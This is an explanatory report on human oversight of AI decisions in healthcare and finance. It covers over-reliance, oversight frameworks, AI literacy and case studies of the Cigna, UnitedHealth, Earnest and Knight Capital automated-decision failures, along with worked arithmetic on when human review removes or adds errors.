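# Human oversight and over-reliance on AI decisions in healthcare and finance, and the role of organisational AI literacy

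## What human oversight, over-reliance and AI literacy mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people checking, correcting or stopping an AI system's output. In hospitals, AI may mark a suspected tumour on a scan or suggest a diagnosis. Insurers use AI to sort claims, and banks use it to score borrowers and advise on investments. Most of these organisations say that a person checks the result. How well that check works depends on what the person does when the AI is wrong.

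A reviewer is the person who checks the AI's output, such as a doctor, loan officer or claims assessor. Reviewers override an output when they replace it with a different one. They over-rely on the AI when they accept a wrong output that they would have rejected after a proper check. AI literacy is a person's knowledge of what an AI system does, where it fails and how to use it. Financial regulators recommend AI literacy training partly to guard against over-reliance.

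AI already contributes to many decisions in both healthcare and finance. In its consultation paper *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, describes wide use in banks' credit-risk work and growing use in insurers' claims handling, with more caution about core front-office decisions. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) cites a Cambridge survey in which 52% of financial-sector respondents were piloting or already scaling AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. In healthcare, Liu and Liu's *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (2026) describes systems that can prepare medical orders, communicate with patients and start multi-step workflows.

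### Two decisions, from input to outcome

A hypothetical but ordinary case shows where people make decisions when a hospital uses AI. A patient arrives in the emergency department after a fall, and a doctor orders a CT scan of the head. The scanner sends the images to the hospital's archive and a copy to an AI system trained on many earlier scans to detect bleeding in the brain. If the score the system computes passes a set threshold, it marks the suspicious region and moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue. The radiologist opens the images, agrees or disagrees with the mark and writes a report. The emergency doctor weighs the report against the patient's condition and decides whether to call a surgeon, keep the patient under observation or send them home.

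Neither of the two people between the AI and the patient here approves the order of the queue. If the system misses a bleed, the scan waits among the routine ones, and the delay has already happened by the time anyone looks at it. The emergency doctor, who sees only the report, may not know that an AI system was involved.

One of the Financial Stability Board's case studies is about a medium-sized regional bank that built an "AI Approver Assistant" for loans to small and medium-sized businesses. The business submits its financial documents, and a generative AI tool (one that produces new text) extracts the figures, drafts a narrative about the borrower's credit and flags possible risks. A human credit approver has this material available when deciding on the loan. Drafting the first version of a credit proposal used to take more than a day and now takes 15 minutes.

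The approver still decides, but from a file that the AI has read first. The bank puts the tool's accuracy in extracting financial data at over 80%. The case study does not give the unit, but if that figure counts single items, up to a fifth of the numbers in a file could be wrong. The bank also found that the tool matched manual review in spotting inconsistencies and signs of fraud in every test case, but the case study omits the number of cases. An approver can catch a misread figure by going back to the borrower's accounts, but probably not by reading only the narrative, where a wrong number looks just like a right one.

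People are often less involved in consumer credit decisions. According to the same consultation, several banks use models to approve or decline applications for credit cards and car loans. In such a set-up, staff would typically choose the cut-off score, review borderline applications and handle complaints, but they would not review most applications.

### What can happen when a person checks an AI

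An AI output is right or wrong, and the reviewer follows it or overrides it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer follows the AI | Reviewer overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance, if a proper check would have caught the error | Appropriate reliance, if the replacement is right |

The two conditions in the bottom row matter because some errors are undetectable from the information available to the reviewer, and because an override can replace one wrong answer with another. For example, a radiologist who accepts an AI's clean reading of a scan has not over-relied on the AI if no human could have seen the bleed.

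Two rates describe how a reviewer performs. The detection rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer catches, and the false override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly replaces. Suppose an AI system judges 100 loan applications and gets 10 wrong. A loan officer who catches 6 of the 10 has a detection rate of 60%. If the officer also replaces 9 of the 90 correct judgements, the false override rate is 10%. Neither rate is enough to judge a reviewer on its own, since an officer who rejected every output would have a perfect detection rate.

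Over-reliance is a behaviour, and it differs from trust, which is an attitude. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses this distinction in its review of the research, noting that trust shapes the intention to rely on a system but that people also rely on it to save time or reduce their workload. A credit approver can distrust an AI assistant and still sign off its figures at the end of a long day. Surveys of how much staff trust an AI system are therefore weak evidence of how often they accept its mistakes.

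Automation bias is the human tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence. It is one of several causes of over-reliance, although many writers, and in places the Financial Stability Board, use the two terms as synonyms. The distinction affects which remedy will work. Teaching loan officers about the computer's failings might help if they accept wrong scores because they defer to computers, but it probably won't if they do so because they have four minutes per file. Ibrahim and colleagues add organisational and software causes, such as managers who treat the AI as an authority and screens that make acceptance effortless.

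Under-reliance can also be a settled tendency to reject correct machine advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Ibrahim and colleagues trace under-reliance to overconfidence in one's own judgement, past machine errors and discomfort with automation. A hospital doctor, for example, might dismiss a correct warning because the last three were false.

The table works better for outputs that are either right or wrong, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, than for outputs that can be partly right. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text to answer questions and draft documents, often produce partly right answers. For example, a credit narrative drafted by an LLM may contain nine correct figures and one wrong one, and the reviewer has to find the wrong figure before they can override it.

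These worries predate modern AI and came out of research on cockpits and industrial control rooms. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process control, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a plant leaves its operators with two jobs they are badly placed to do: watching a system that rarely fails, and taking over when it does, with skills they no longer practise. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots used automated aids and popularised the term "automation bias". They distinguished errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, where they follow a wrong instruction. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". The missed bleed at the bottom of the queue is an error of omission, which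 reviewers may find harder to guard against than an error of commission because there is no output in front of them to question.

### Forms of oversight

"A human checks it" can describe very different arrangements. The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 consultation lists six.

| Form | What people do | The Board's example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every AI decision | Approving a health insurance claim |
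| AI-in-the-loop | Stay in control, with AI helping them to monitor | Responding to automated alerts |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when needed | Taking over from a chatbot when a customer seems frustrated |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has, set its limits and manage its overall effect | Highly autonomous systems such as AI agents |
| Kill switch | Halt the AI or restrict what it can do | Disabling algorithmic trading |
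| Contestability | Hear appeals and put wrong decisions right | A customer appealing against a refused loan |

A bank can combine these forms of oversight, which do not form a hierarchy. For example, it might have staff approve each business loan, keep a switch that turns the scoring model off and let refused applicants appeal. Contestability differs from the rest because it relies on the customer to notice the error. An applicant may not know why a model wrongly refused them, and is unlikely to complain about being wrongly approved.

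The labels also depend on which decision is being considered. In another of the Board's case studies, a large international bank uses an AI agent to look for new patterns of fraud and propose rules for catching them. The bank's fraud team approves every new rule before it takes effect, and the Board describes this as human-in-the-loop oversight. That description is accurate for the rules, but the bank processes millions of payments a day, and nobody could review each one that a rule stops. When a rule blocks a customer's card payment in a shop, that decision is automated, even though a person approved the rule.

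Human-in-the-loop is formally the strictest form of oversight, which is perhaps why organisations find it the most reassuring. The Board, however, lists the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight among common misconceptions about AI. Its test is whether the humans have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The radiologist in the earlier example is trained to read the scan unaided and writes the report, so has both the ability and the authority, but the incentive is less certain in a department that counts scans per hour.

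Checking every decision also becomes impractical as AI agents multiply, because an agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal. In its final guidance, published in October 2026, the Board asks firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

Medicine has no equally official list, but Liu and Liu proposed a five-level scale of clinical autonomy in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026:

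- **A0, informational support:** the system supplies information.
- **A1, advisory decision support:** it recommends something.
- **A2, human-confirmed execution:** it prepares an action, such as an order, which a person must authorise before release.
- **A3, bounded delegated action:** it acts within set limits without a person's approval for that case.
- **A4, adaptive autonomous management:** it manages care autonomously and adapts as it goes.

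Liu and Liu draw two boundaries on this scale. The first separates A1 from A2, where the system begins to prepare actions that are ready to carry out and a person must give explicit, informed authorisation for the particular case. The second separates A2 from A3, where that authorisation is no longer required. A human decides on both sides of the first boundary, but agreeing with the system takes less effort at A2. A doctor who accepts advice at A1 still has to write the order, while at A2 the doctor only has to click. Disagreeing takes as much work at A2 as it did at A1.

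The scale applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, so one product can sit at several levels. In the emergency department, the mark on the scan is advice, which is A1. The change to the queue takes effect without anyone approving it for that patient, so it seems to be A3 by Liu and Liu's definition, even if the hospital thinks of the whole product as advisory. Liu and Liu present the scale as a proposal and say that independent evaluation has not yet established whether different people would classify the same system alike. They also treat greater autonomy as optional and say that some tasks should stay at A1 or A2.

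### Individual and organisational AI literacy

A loan officer shows individual AI literacy by, for example, knowing that the bank's extraction tool tends to misread scanned documents and checking those figures by hand. Organisational AI literacy is the capacity of a whole hospital, insurer or bank, from the board to front-line staff, to know the limits of its AI systems and act on that knowledge. The bank in this example could make the tool display the source page beside each figure, or stop using it on scanned documents. Organisational literacy matters most for the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, because the provider that built the system will not know the deployer's patients or customers.

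The Financial Stability Board describes three layers of this capacity. All staff need enough grounding to recognise inappropriate use, errors, unusual model behaviour and their own automation bias. Specialists (developers, validators who test models independently, risk managers, auditors and compliance teams) should also understand topics such as drift, where a model's performance changes because the data or the world has changed. Senior managers and board members need to know enough to make informed decisions about where the organisation should use AI and to judge what could go wrong.

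Knowledge in one layer of an organisation can be wasted if another layer lacks it. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found firms that had deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, and that had no clear route for raising risks when they emerged. An employee at such a firm could have spotted a fault and not known whom to tell.

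Organisational AI literacy shows mostly in routines. Hospitals can practise local validation, testing an AI system on their own patients before and during use. Banks have model risk management: they list, test, approve and monitor the models they rely on for decisions.

The claim that training individuals makes them catch more AI errors is separate from the claim that an organisation's knowledge leads it to build better controls, and either could be true without the other. A bank might train all its loan officers to catch errors but give them no time to check anything. A well-informed organisation can also prevent errors that its reviewers would never have caught. The Board gives the example of a large international bank that developed a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to outperform the existing non-AI model. Tests showed that it did not do so consistently,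 and that its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one, so no trader had to decide whether to override the new model.

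## Cases of wrong automated decisions in healthcare and finance

The bank that postponed its trading model found the weakness before it cost anyone money. When an organisation misses a weakness, outsiders tend to learn of it through news reports, lawsuits or regulators, and these accounts are detailed but often disputed. Two well-documented healthcare cases concern American health insurers and were still in court in late 2026. Two in finance ended in settlements with the authorities.

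| Case | What the system did | Who could check it | How firm the facts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna, PxDx | Marked claims for denial when test and diagnosis did not match | Cigna's own doctors | Journalists reported them from internal records; Cigna disputes the account; lawsuit pending |
| UnitedHealth, nH Predict | Predicted how many days of care a patient needed | Care coordinators and doctors | Plaintiffs allege that it replaced doctors' decisions; UnitedHealth denies this; lawsuit pending |
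| Earnest | Scored loan applicants and rejected some outright | Underwriters | Settlement in 2025 without admission; Earnest denies the allegations |
| Knight Capital | Sent share orders to the market | Technicians and trading staff | Loss undisputed; settlement with the regulator in 2013 |

### Cigna's denials in batches

Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former executives told ProPublica, which investigated the insurer Cigna with The Capitol Forum in 2023, that processing a single denial could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna therefore often used to find it cheaper to pay for a low-cost test than to deny the claim.

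PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", removed most of that cost. Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures and the illnesses for which it would accept each one. Software compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and marks the claim for denial if the two don't match. The claim then goes to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. According to former employees, medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 claims took ten seconds.

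Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the company's internal records. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February. The average is slightly misleading, because a doctor who signs 50 denials at once has probably not looked at any of the claims.

As former staff describe it, PxDx is a lookup list that does not learn from data, so it barely qualifies as AI. The case still matters for AI oversight because the weakness was in the doctors' review. Doctors who never see the file cannot tell a wrong denial from a right one, so they would catch almost no wrong denials however well Cigna trained them.

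Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of the denials. In the autumn of 2021 his own doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain and ordered a blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though a patient needs the test to find out whether he has one. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour in June 2022, seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The second doctor gave a reason specific to this patient but still upheld the wrong decision, so having a doctor open the file would not always have been enough to prevent a wrong denial.

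Cigna seems to have understood its system fairly well. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It estimated in an internal presentation that it would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, save about $2.4 million and create a "negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. In another document, it estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. A former executive who helped conceive the system said he and his colleagues had thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, and that the legal department approved it. ProPublica's account includes no Cigna estimate of how many denials were medically wrong, the figure anyone overseeing the system would need first.

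Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that nobody lost treatment, because the reviews took place after the care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created PxDx, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. But he also said that no doctor or nurse reviews them. He had no reason to make his own system look bad, so his statement is some evidence against Cigna's denial.

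The harm to each patient was mostly a bill, typically for a few hundred dollars. The total harm depends on how many of the denials were wrong, and the published records don't include that number.

Two Cigna members sued the company in a federal court in California in July 2023. The Hospitalist reported their claim that Cigna breaks state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) framed the legal question as whether an algorithm can supply the individual review that California requires or whether only a person can. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reported that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million members.

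### UnitedHealth's predicted lengths of stay

Whereas PxDx dealt with bills for past care, the nH Predict dispute is about care that patients still needed. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of Medicare, which is the US public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over. When a member leaves hospital after breaking a hip, for example, the plan may pay for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, and somebody has to decide when the payments stop. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict to estimate how long such care should last. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a 2026 article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, the tool makes this estimate, in days, by comparing each new patient with about six million others.

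The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict to make such decisions in place of doctors. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) calls that allegation false. The company's lawyers had earlier objected to what they called the "faulty premise" that the tool makes coverage decisions, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The judge left that question for a later stage.

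UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of medical directors and care coordinators had taken part in decisions to issue the notices that end coverage. The dispute is over how free they were to disagree with the tool's prediction. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, a coordinator could have given one patient an extra week by giving others less. But no coordinator could have met it while correcting a tool whose predictions were too short for most patients. Such a target would remove the incentive to intervene even for staff who knew the tool's faults well.

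Many accounts of the case give nH Predict an error rate of 90%, a figure based on appeals. According to the complaint, about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and about 90% of those appeals succeeded. At those rates, out of 10,000 denials, 20 patients would appeal and 18 would win, while nobody would re-examine the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the error rate lower than 90% among those who didn't. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, and some of them may have had the strongest cases.

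A high success rate on appeal is also weak evidence against this tool. HEALTH CARE un-covered cites federal investigators who found that, across Medicare Advantage plans, about 95% of the denied nursing stays that patients appealed were eventually approved, compared with 97% for requests that naviHealth had processed. The gap is small, so either first decisions on nursing care are often wrong whoever makes them, or plans tend to give way once a patient objects.

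The change in denial rates after the tool's introduction is more suggestive. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota cites an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but it does not show whether the increase came from the tool's predictions or from other changes when naviHealth took over the work, including staff targets.

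The lawsuit may never establish whether the predictions were accurate, because the plaintiffs could win without showing that any were wrong. They filed seven claims in November 2023, and in February 2025 the judge dismissed five because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining two are contract claims. UnitedHealth told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide their insurance claims, and the plaintiffs say the company broke this promise.

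The case may reveal more about UnitedHealth's oversight of nH Predict. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents on how the tool works, what the company hoped to gain from it and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also disclose how it evaluated and paid the coordinators, who sits on its AI Review Board and what that board wrote about the tool. The company had argued that the board's work was irrelevant. The order does not cover the tool's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, so the plaintiffs may learn how UnitedHealth supervised the tool without being able to test it. Hilton reported in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that the material ran to tens of thousands of documents.

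No court has yet ruled on how UnitedHealth used the tool. By August 2026 the lawyers had taken no depositions on the facts. On 1 September, according to the *Scheduling Order* (2026), the judge let UnitedHealth add a defence, the filed rate doctrine, which bars claims that attack prices a regulator has approved. She also moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to 14 October and asked both sides to propose new dates for other steps. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for a class action and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027, but both dates may be delayed. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

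### Earnest's overrides without rules

The Massachusetts Attorney General's case against Earnest, a US student lender, was partly that staff had plenty of freedom to disagree with the company's model. The Attorney General announced a $2.5 million settlement on 10 July 2025 in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The details are in the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which both sides agreed to in place of a lawsuit. Earnest denies the allegations and admitted nothing, so the agreement gives only the state's account of events.

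An application passed through up to three automated stages. The first two removed applicants who failed fixed rules or a quick score. A model then computed a risk score for the rest, and this score served as a recommendation on whether to lend and at what interest rate. The agreement calls all of these models artificial intelligence, but its definition covers any algorithm used in automated lending decisions. The early model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard whose variables and weights were chosen by people.

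Until September 2017, one of those variables was the Cohort Default Rate, a government measure of how often a college's former students default on their loans. Even a careful borrower lost points for other people's defaults if their college had a high rate. According to the Attorney General's Office, the variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms. Lawyers use the term disparate impact when a rule that is the same for everyone weighs more heavily on one group. The state alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Until June 2023, a separate rule rejected every applicant who had neither US citizenship nor a green card, without any assessment of whether they could repay.

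Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. But the state says ordinary underwriters overrode the model on both approvals and prices until 2018. They had a five-page list of factors to consider and no guidance on how to weigh them. An underwriter could offer a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm even when the model's score indicated a higher rate. Underwriters discussed one another's biases in internal messages, and some applicants with similar finances got different results.

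Some of those overrides may have been right, but nobody could have worked out the false override rate because Earnest had no practice for recording overrides. The company also lost the chance to learn from its underwriters, since repeated corrections in the same direction would have been a sign of a fault in the model.

The state also alleges that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to reproduce the decisions of its refinancing business. Any bias in the underwriters' decisions could then have passed into the software, where it would have looked like consistent policy. Human review is less useful when the model has learned from the same people who review it, because both tend to make the same mistakes.

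Staff also had trouble explaining the results. US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. Earnest's employees chose these from a drop-down menu that lacked some of the variables in the models, such as the rank of the applicant's school. When the true reason was missing, they picked another. At one point the company used a separate model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce a reason, an employee had to work out why the lending model had rejected the applicant, without being able to see how it had reached its score. Applicants who received a wrong reason would have had little idea what to contest.

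Earnest's policy was that its compliance officer should receive written confirmation that each new lending criterion met fair-lending rules, but according to the state, the officer never received any.

The agreement does not include the number of applicants affected or an estimate of their losses. Most of its remedies apply to the organisation. Earnest must keep an inventory of its models, test them every year for discrimination, and keep records of its lending decisions for four years. It must also set up an internal oversight team to which any employee can report a concern without reprisal. It can no longer use the Cohort Default Rate or the school's rank. The agreement also requires training for underwriters in discrimination and consumer law, but not in how the models work or when to distrust them.

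### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Software can do great damage without any AI. Knight Capital, a US brokerage, used an automated router called SMARS to break customers' large "parent" orders for shares into smaller "child" orders and send them to the market. Knight changed the router's code in 2012. According to Feldman's summary of the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's servers, and no colleague checked. The old code on that server had once included a feature that stopped it from sending child orders when the parent order was complete, but Knight had since moved the feature and never retested the old code without it.

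On the morning of 1 August, the server began sending a continuous stream of orders. While processing 212 small customer orders, the router sent millions of orders in 45 minutes and made over 4 million trades, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others, according to the same order. The firm lost more than $460 million on those positions, which took it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

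No reviewer can approve 1,500 trades a second, so people had to intervene before the market opened or use a switch that stopped everything. One of Knight's own systems sent staff 97 emails before trading began, each pointing to an error in the router, and the SEC found that the firm did not act on them that day. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note on the case, explains that staff generally did not read the emails when they arrived because the company had not designed them as alerts. Even staff trained to understand the router would have needed a reason to read them.

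The SEC charged Knight with lacking adequate controls. A simple comparison of the router's incoming and outgoing orders would have shown 212 going in and millions coming out. Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's mistake cost the firm itself $460 million, far more than the fine, and it knew within the hour that something had gone badly wrong. A wrong denial, by contrast, saves an insurer money unless the patient appeals. Cigna could run PxDx for more than a decade without any comparable signal, and would have had to spend its own money to look for wrong denials.

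### Whom the public blames

A doctor's signature might also seem to offer some protection to an organisation's reputation when an AI gets something wrong. Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 299 and 602 participants, published in *npj Digital Public Health* in 2026. Participants read about a hospital that had missed a diagnosis, then judged how responsible the hospital was and whether they would complain or sue.

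The first experiment varied whether the error came from an AI, a human doctor or both. Participants held the hospital more responsible when AI was involved than when a doctor alone had made the mistake. They were also more inclined to file a complaint or consider legal action, according to a summary by the University of Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science. Kim links this to a belief that AI cannot diagnose one's own particular condition.

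The second experiment varied how the doctor and the AI worked together. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes three versions:

- **Autonomous:** the AI does the main task and the doctor has only a limited oversight role.
- **Sequential:** the AI produces an output, which the doctor then reviews or builds on.
- **Interactive:** the doctor makes an independent assessment and actively works the AI's input into it.

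Nominal review did little to protect the hospital, but when the doctor was fully involved, participants held it significantly less responsible and said they were less likely to complain.

This should worry any organisation that counts on a signature to deflect blame. Van Terheyden's letter from Cigna bore a doctor's signature, but its vague wording made him suspect that she had not taken much care with his case. Blame is still a poor measure of how well oversight works. The hospital missed the diagnosis in every version of the story, so the fully involved doctor caught no more than the nominal one. Participants were still more lenient when the doctor was fully involved, apparently because they were rewarding effort.

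Hospitals that want this leniency can have doctors assess patients independently, which takes time, or they can make a cursory review sound thorough. The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative clinical process, but this is good advice only if the description is true. The experiments measured what people said they would do after reading a story, but a patient who has been harmed may react differently, and may never learn that an AI was involved.

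### How often such failures happen, and whether knowledge prevents them

None of the four cases yields a rate of wrong decisions. ProPublica could not establish how many claims PxDx approved, and nobody outside Cigna has checked a sample of the denials. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the data behind nH Predict, and Earnest did not record its overrides. Knight's disaster was a single 45-minute event, which does not show how often other brokers come close to a similar failure. To count errors, researchers need a full record of a system's outputs and of what happened afterwards, as they had for a sepsis-warning model and a care-management algorithm in US hospitals.

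Public cases are also a skewed sample, because patients have no reason to complain when an insurer wrongly pays a bill. Errors that a reviewer catches rarely make the news either, which makes human review look worse than it is, although errors that nobody notices have the opposite effect.

Earnest and Knight might have avoided trouble if they had understood their systems better. A test for disparate impact would probably have exposed the problem with the Cohort Default Rate, and a retest of the old code would probably have shown that the server no longer stopped when it should. But after any failure, someone can name a test that would have caught it. Other firms may have skipped the same tests without harm, or run them and failed in some other way. Case reports leave out both groups, so they don't show whether a better understanding of these systems generally prevents failures.

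A lack of understanding does not explain Cigna's case well, because its staff had forecast the extra denials, the savings, the unhappy customers and the low rate of appeal, and the company still went ahead. If the reports of naviHealth's 1% target are right, its coordinators were in a similar position, because it would not have been safe for them to depart from a prediction even if they knew it was wrong. To find out whether better-informed organisations make fewer such mistakes, researchers would need to compare them with less well-informed ones that run similar systems under similar financial pressures.

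## When human review removes errors and when it adds them

If Earnest had recorded its underwriters' overrides, it could have used three numbers to tell whether the overrides improved the lending model's decisions or made them worse: the model's error rate (e), the underwriters' detection rate (d) and their false override rate (f).

### The arithmetic of review

A decision can still be wrong after review because the reviewer missed an AI error, which happens in e(1 − d) of all cases, or because the reviewer replaced a correct output, which happens in (1 − e)f of them. Assume for now that every justified override produces the right answer. The error rate after review is then

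e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

If an AI system gets a share e of decisions wrong without review, and reviewers correct a share d of those errors but turn a share f of the correct decisions into errors, then review reduces errors only if the share of decisions it corrects, e·d, exceeds the share it makes wrong, (1 − e)·f.

Suppose loan officers review an AI's decisions on 1,000 applications, catching 60% of its wrong decisions and overriding 4% of its correct ones. Whether their review removes more errors than it adds depends on how accurate the AI is.

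| | AI wrong in 5% of cases | AI wrong in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50 | 200 |
| AI errors the officers miss | 20 | 80 |
| Correct outputs they wrongly replace | 38 | 32 |
| Errors after review | 58 | 112 |

The officers are equally skilled in both columns, yet they add 8 errors in one and remove 88 in the other. They add as many errors as they remove when the AI is wrong in f/(d + f) of cases, which is 6.25% here.

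When the AI is fairly accurate, the false override rate matters more than it seems to, because it applies to the 950 applications the AI decides correctly, while the detection rate applies only to the 50 it gets wrong. Raising d from 60% to 80% would cut the errors from 58 to 48, barely better than the 50 with no review. Halving f to 2% instead would cut them to 39, almost as good as catching every AI error with f unchanged (38). Training loan officers only to spot AI mistakes could increase errors if it also makes them distrust the AI's correct decisions.

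Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect signals in noise, helps explain why d and f often rise together. It treats a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones as separate from the amount of evidence the reviewer wants before acting. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to oversight, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures of accuracy and agreement hide shifts in the evidence threshold.

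A reviewer who needs less evidence to override the AI corrects more of its wrong outputs but also overrides more of its right ones. In the theory's standard model, if the loan officers above had the same ability but waited until they were surer before overriding, their detection rate would be about 37% and their false override rate 1%. With the AI that is wrong in 5% of cases, total errors would fall from 58 to 41. With the worse AI, they would rise from 112 to 133. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical of the AI therefore reduces errors only when the AI is wrong often enough.

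The assumption that a justified override is right always holds when there are only two possible answers, since rejecting a wrong "decline" leaves "approve". It can fail for a misread income figure or a diagnosis, because the reviewer may replace one wrong answer with another. If reviewers find the right answer in only 80% of their justified overrides, the break-even error rate in the example rises from 6.25% to 7.7%. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation based on the US food-assistance programme, includes this success rate as a separate variable. In the version where people reviewed only AI-flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions reached the error target if reviewers corrected every real error among the flags, but only 17 did if reviewers corrected 60%. The failed corrections also took up reviewers' time.

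### What mistakes and minutes cost

Some errors cost more than others. A bank that wrongly approves a loan can lose most of the money, while one that wrongly refuses a sound borrower loses only some interest. With the AI that is wrong in 5% of cases, the officers remove 30 errors and add 38, so review is worth having if the average error removed would have cost more than about 1.3 times as much as the average error added. If a bad loan costs the bank $10,000 and refusing a good borrower costs it $1,000, officers who catch only bad loans and whose mistakes are all refusals of good borrowers save $300,000 and lose $38,000. Officers who correct only wrongful refusals and whose mistakes are all approvals of bad loans save $30,000 and lose $380,000.

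Whether human review helps also depends on whose losses are counted. An applicant wrongly refused a mortgage may lose a house, a loss that doesn't appear in the bank's accounts.

At two minutes a case, reviewing 1,000 cases also takes about 33 hours. With the AI that is wrong in 20% of cases, that is 23 minutes for each error removed. With the better AI, the bank pays for the same 33 hours and ends up with more errors than it would have had without review.

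*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes both kinds of cost in a rule for checking data that software has extracted from documents. Let q be the probability that the software has read a field correctly, L the loss from an error, c the cost of a check and r the probability that the field is still wrong after the check. Accepting the field costs (1 − q)L on average and checking it costs c + rL, so a check pays only if

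q < 1 − r − c/L.

If a human check costs $1 and leaves 3% of fields wrong, a field where an error costs $50 is worth checking whenever the model is less than 95% likely to be right. Where an error costs $5, the threshold drops to 77%. A bank that sends every field below 90% confidence to a human would therefore check too few of the $50 fields and too many of the $5 fields.

Selective review can also reduce errors in the example where full review adds them. Suppose the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and 40 of them fall among the 200 cases where it is least confident. If the officers review only those 200 and keep the same detection and false override rates, about 32 errors remain, compared with 50 without review and 58 if they review everything. The work takes less than seven hours. But the officers miss the 10 errors that the AI makes with higher confidence, and they may do worse on the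 200 cases if those are hard for people as well.

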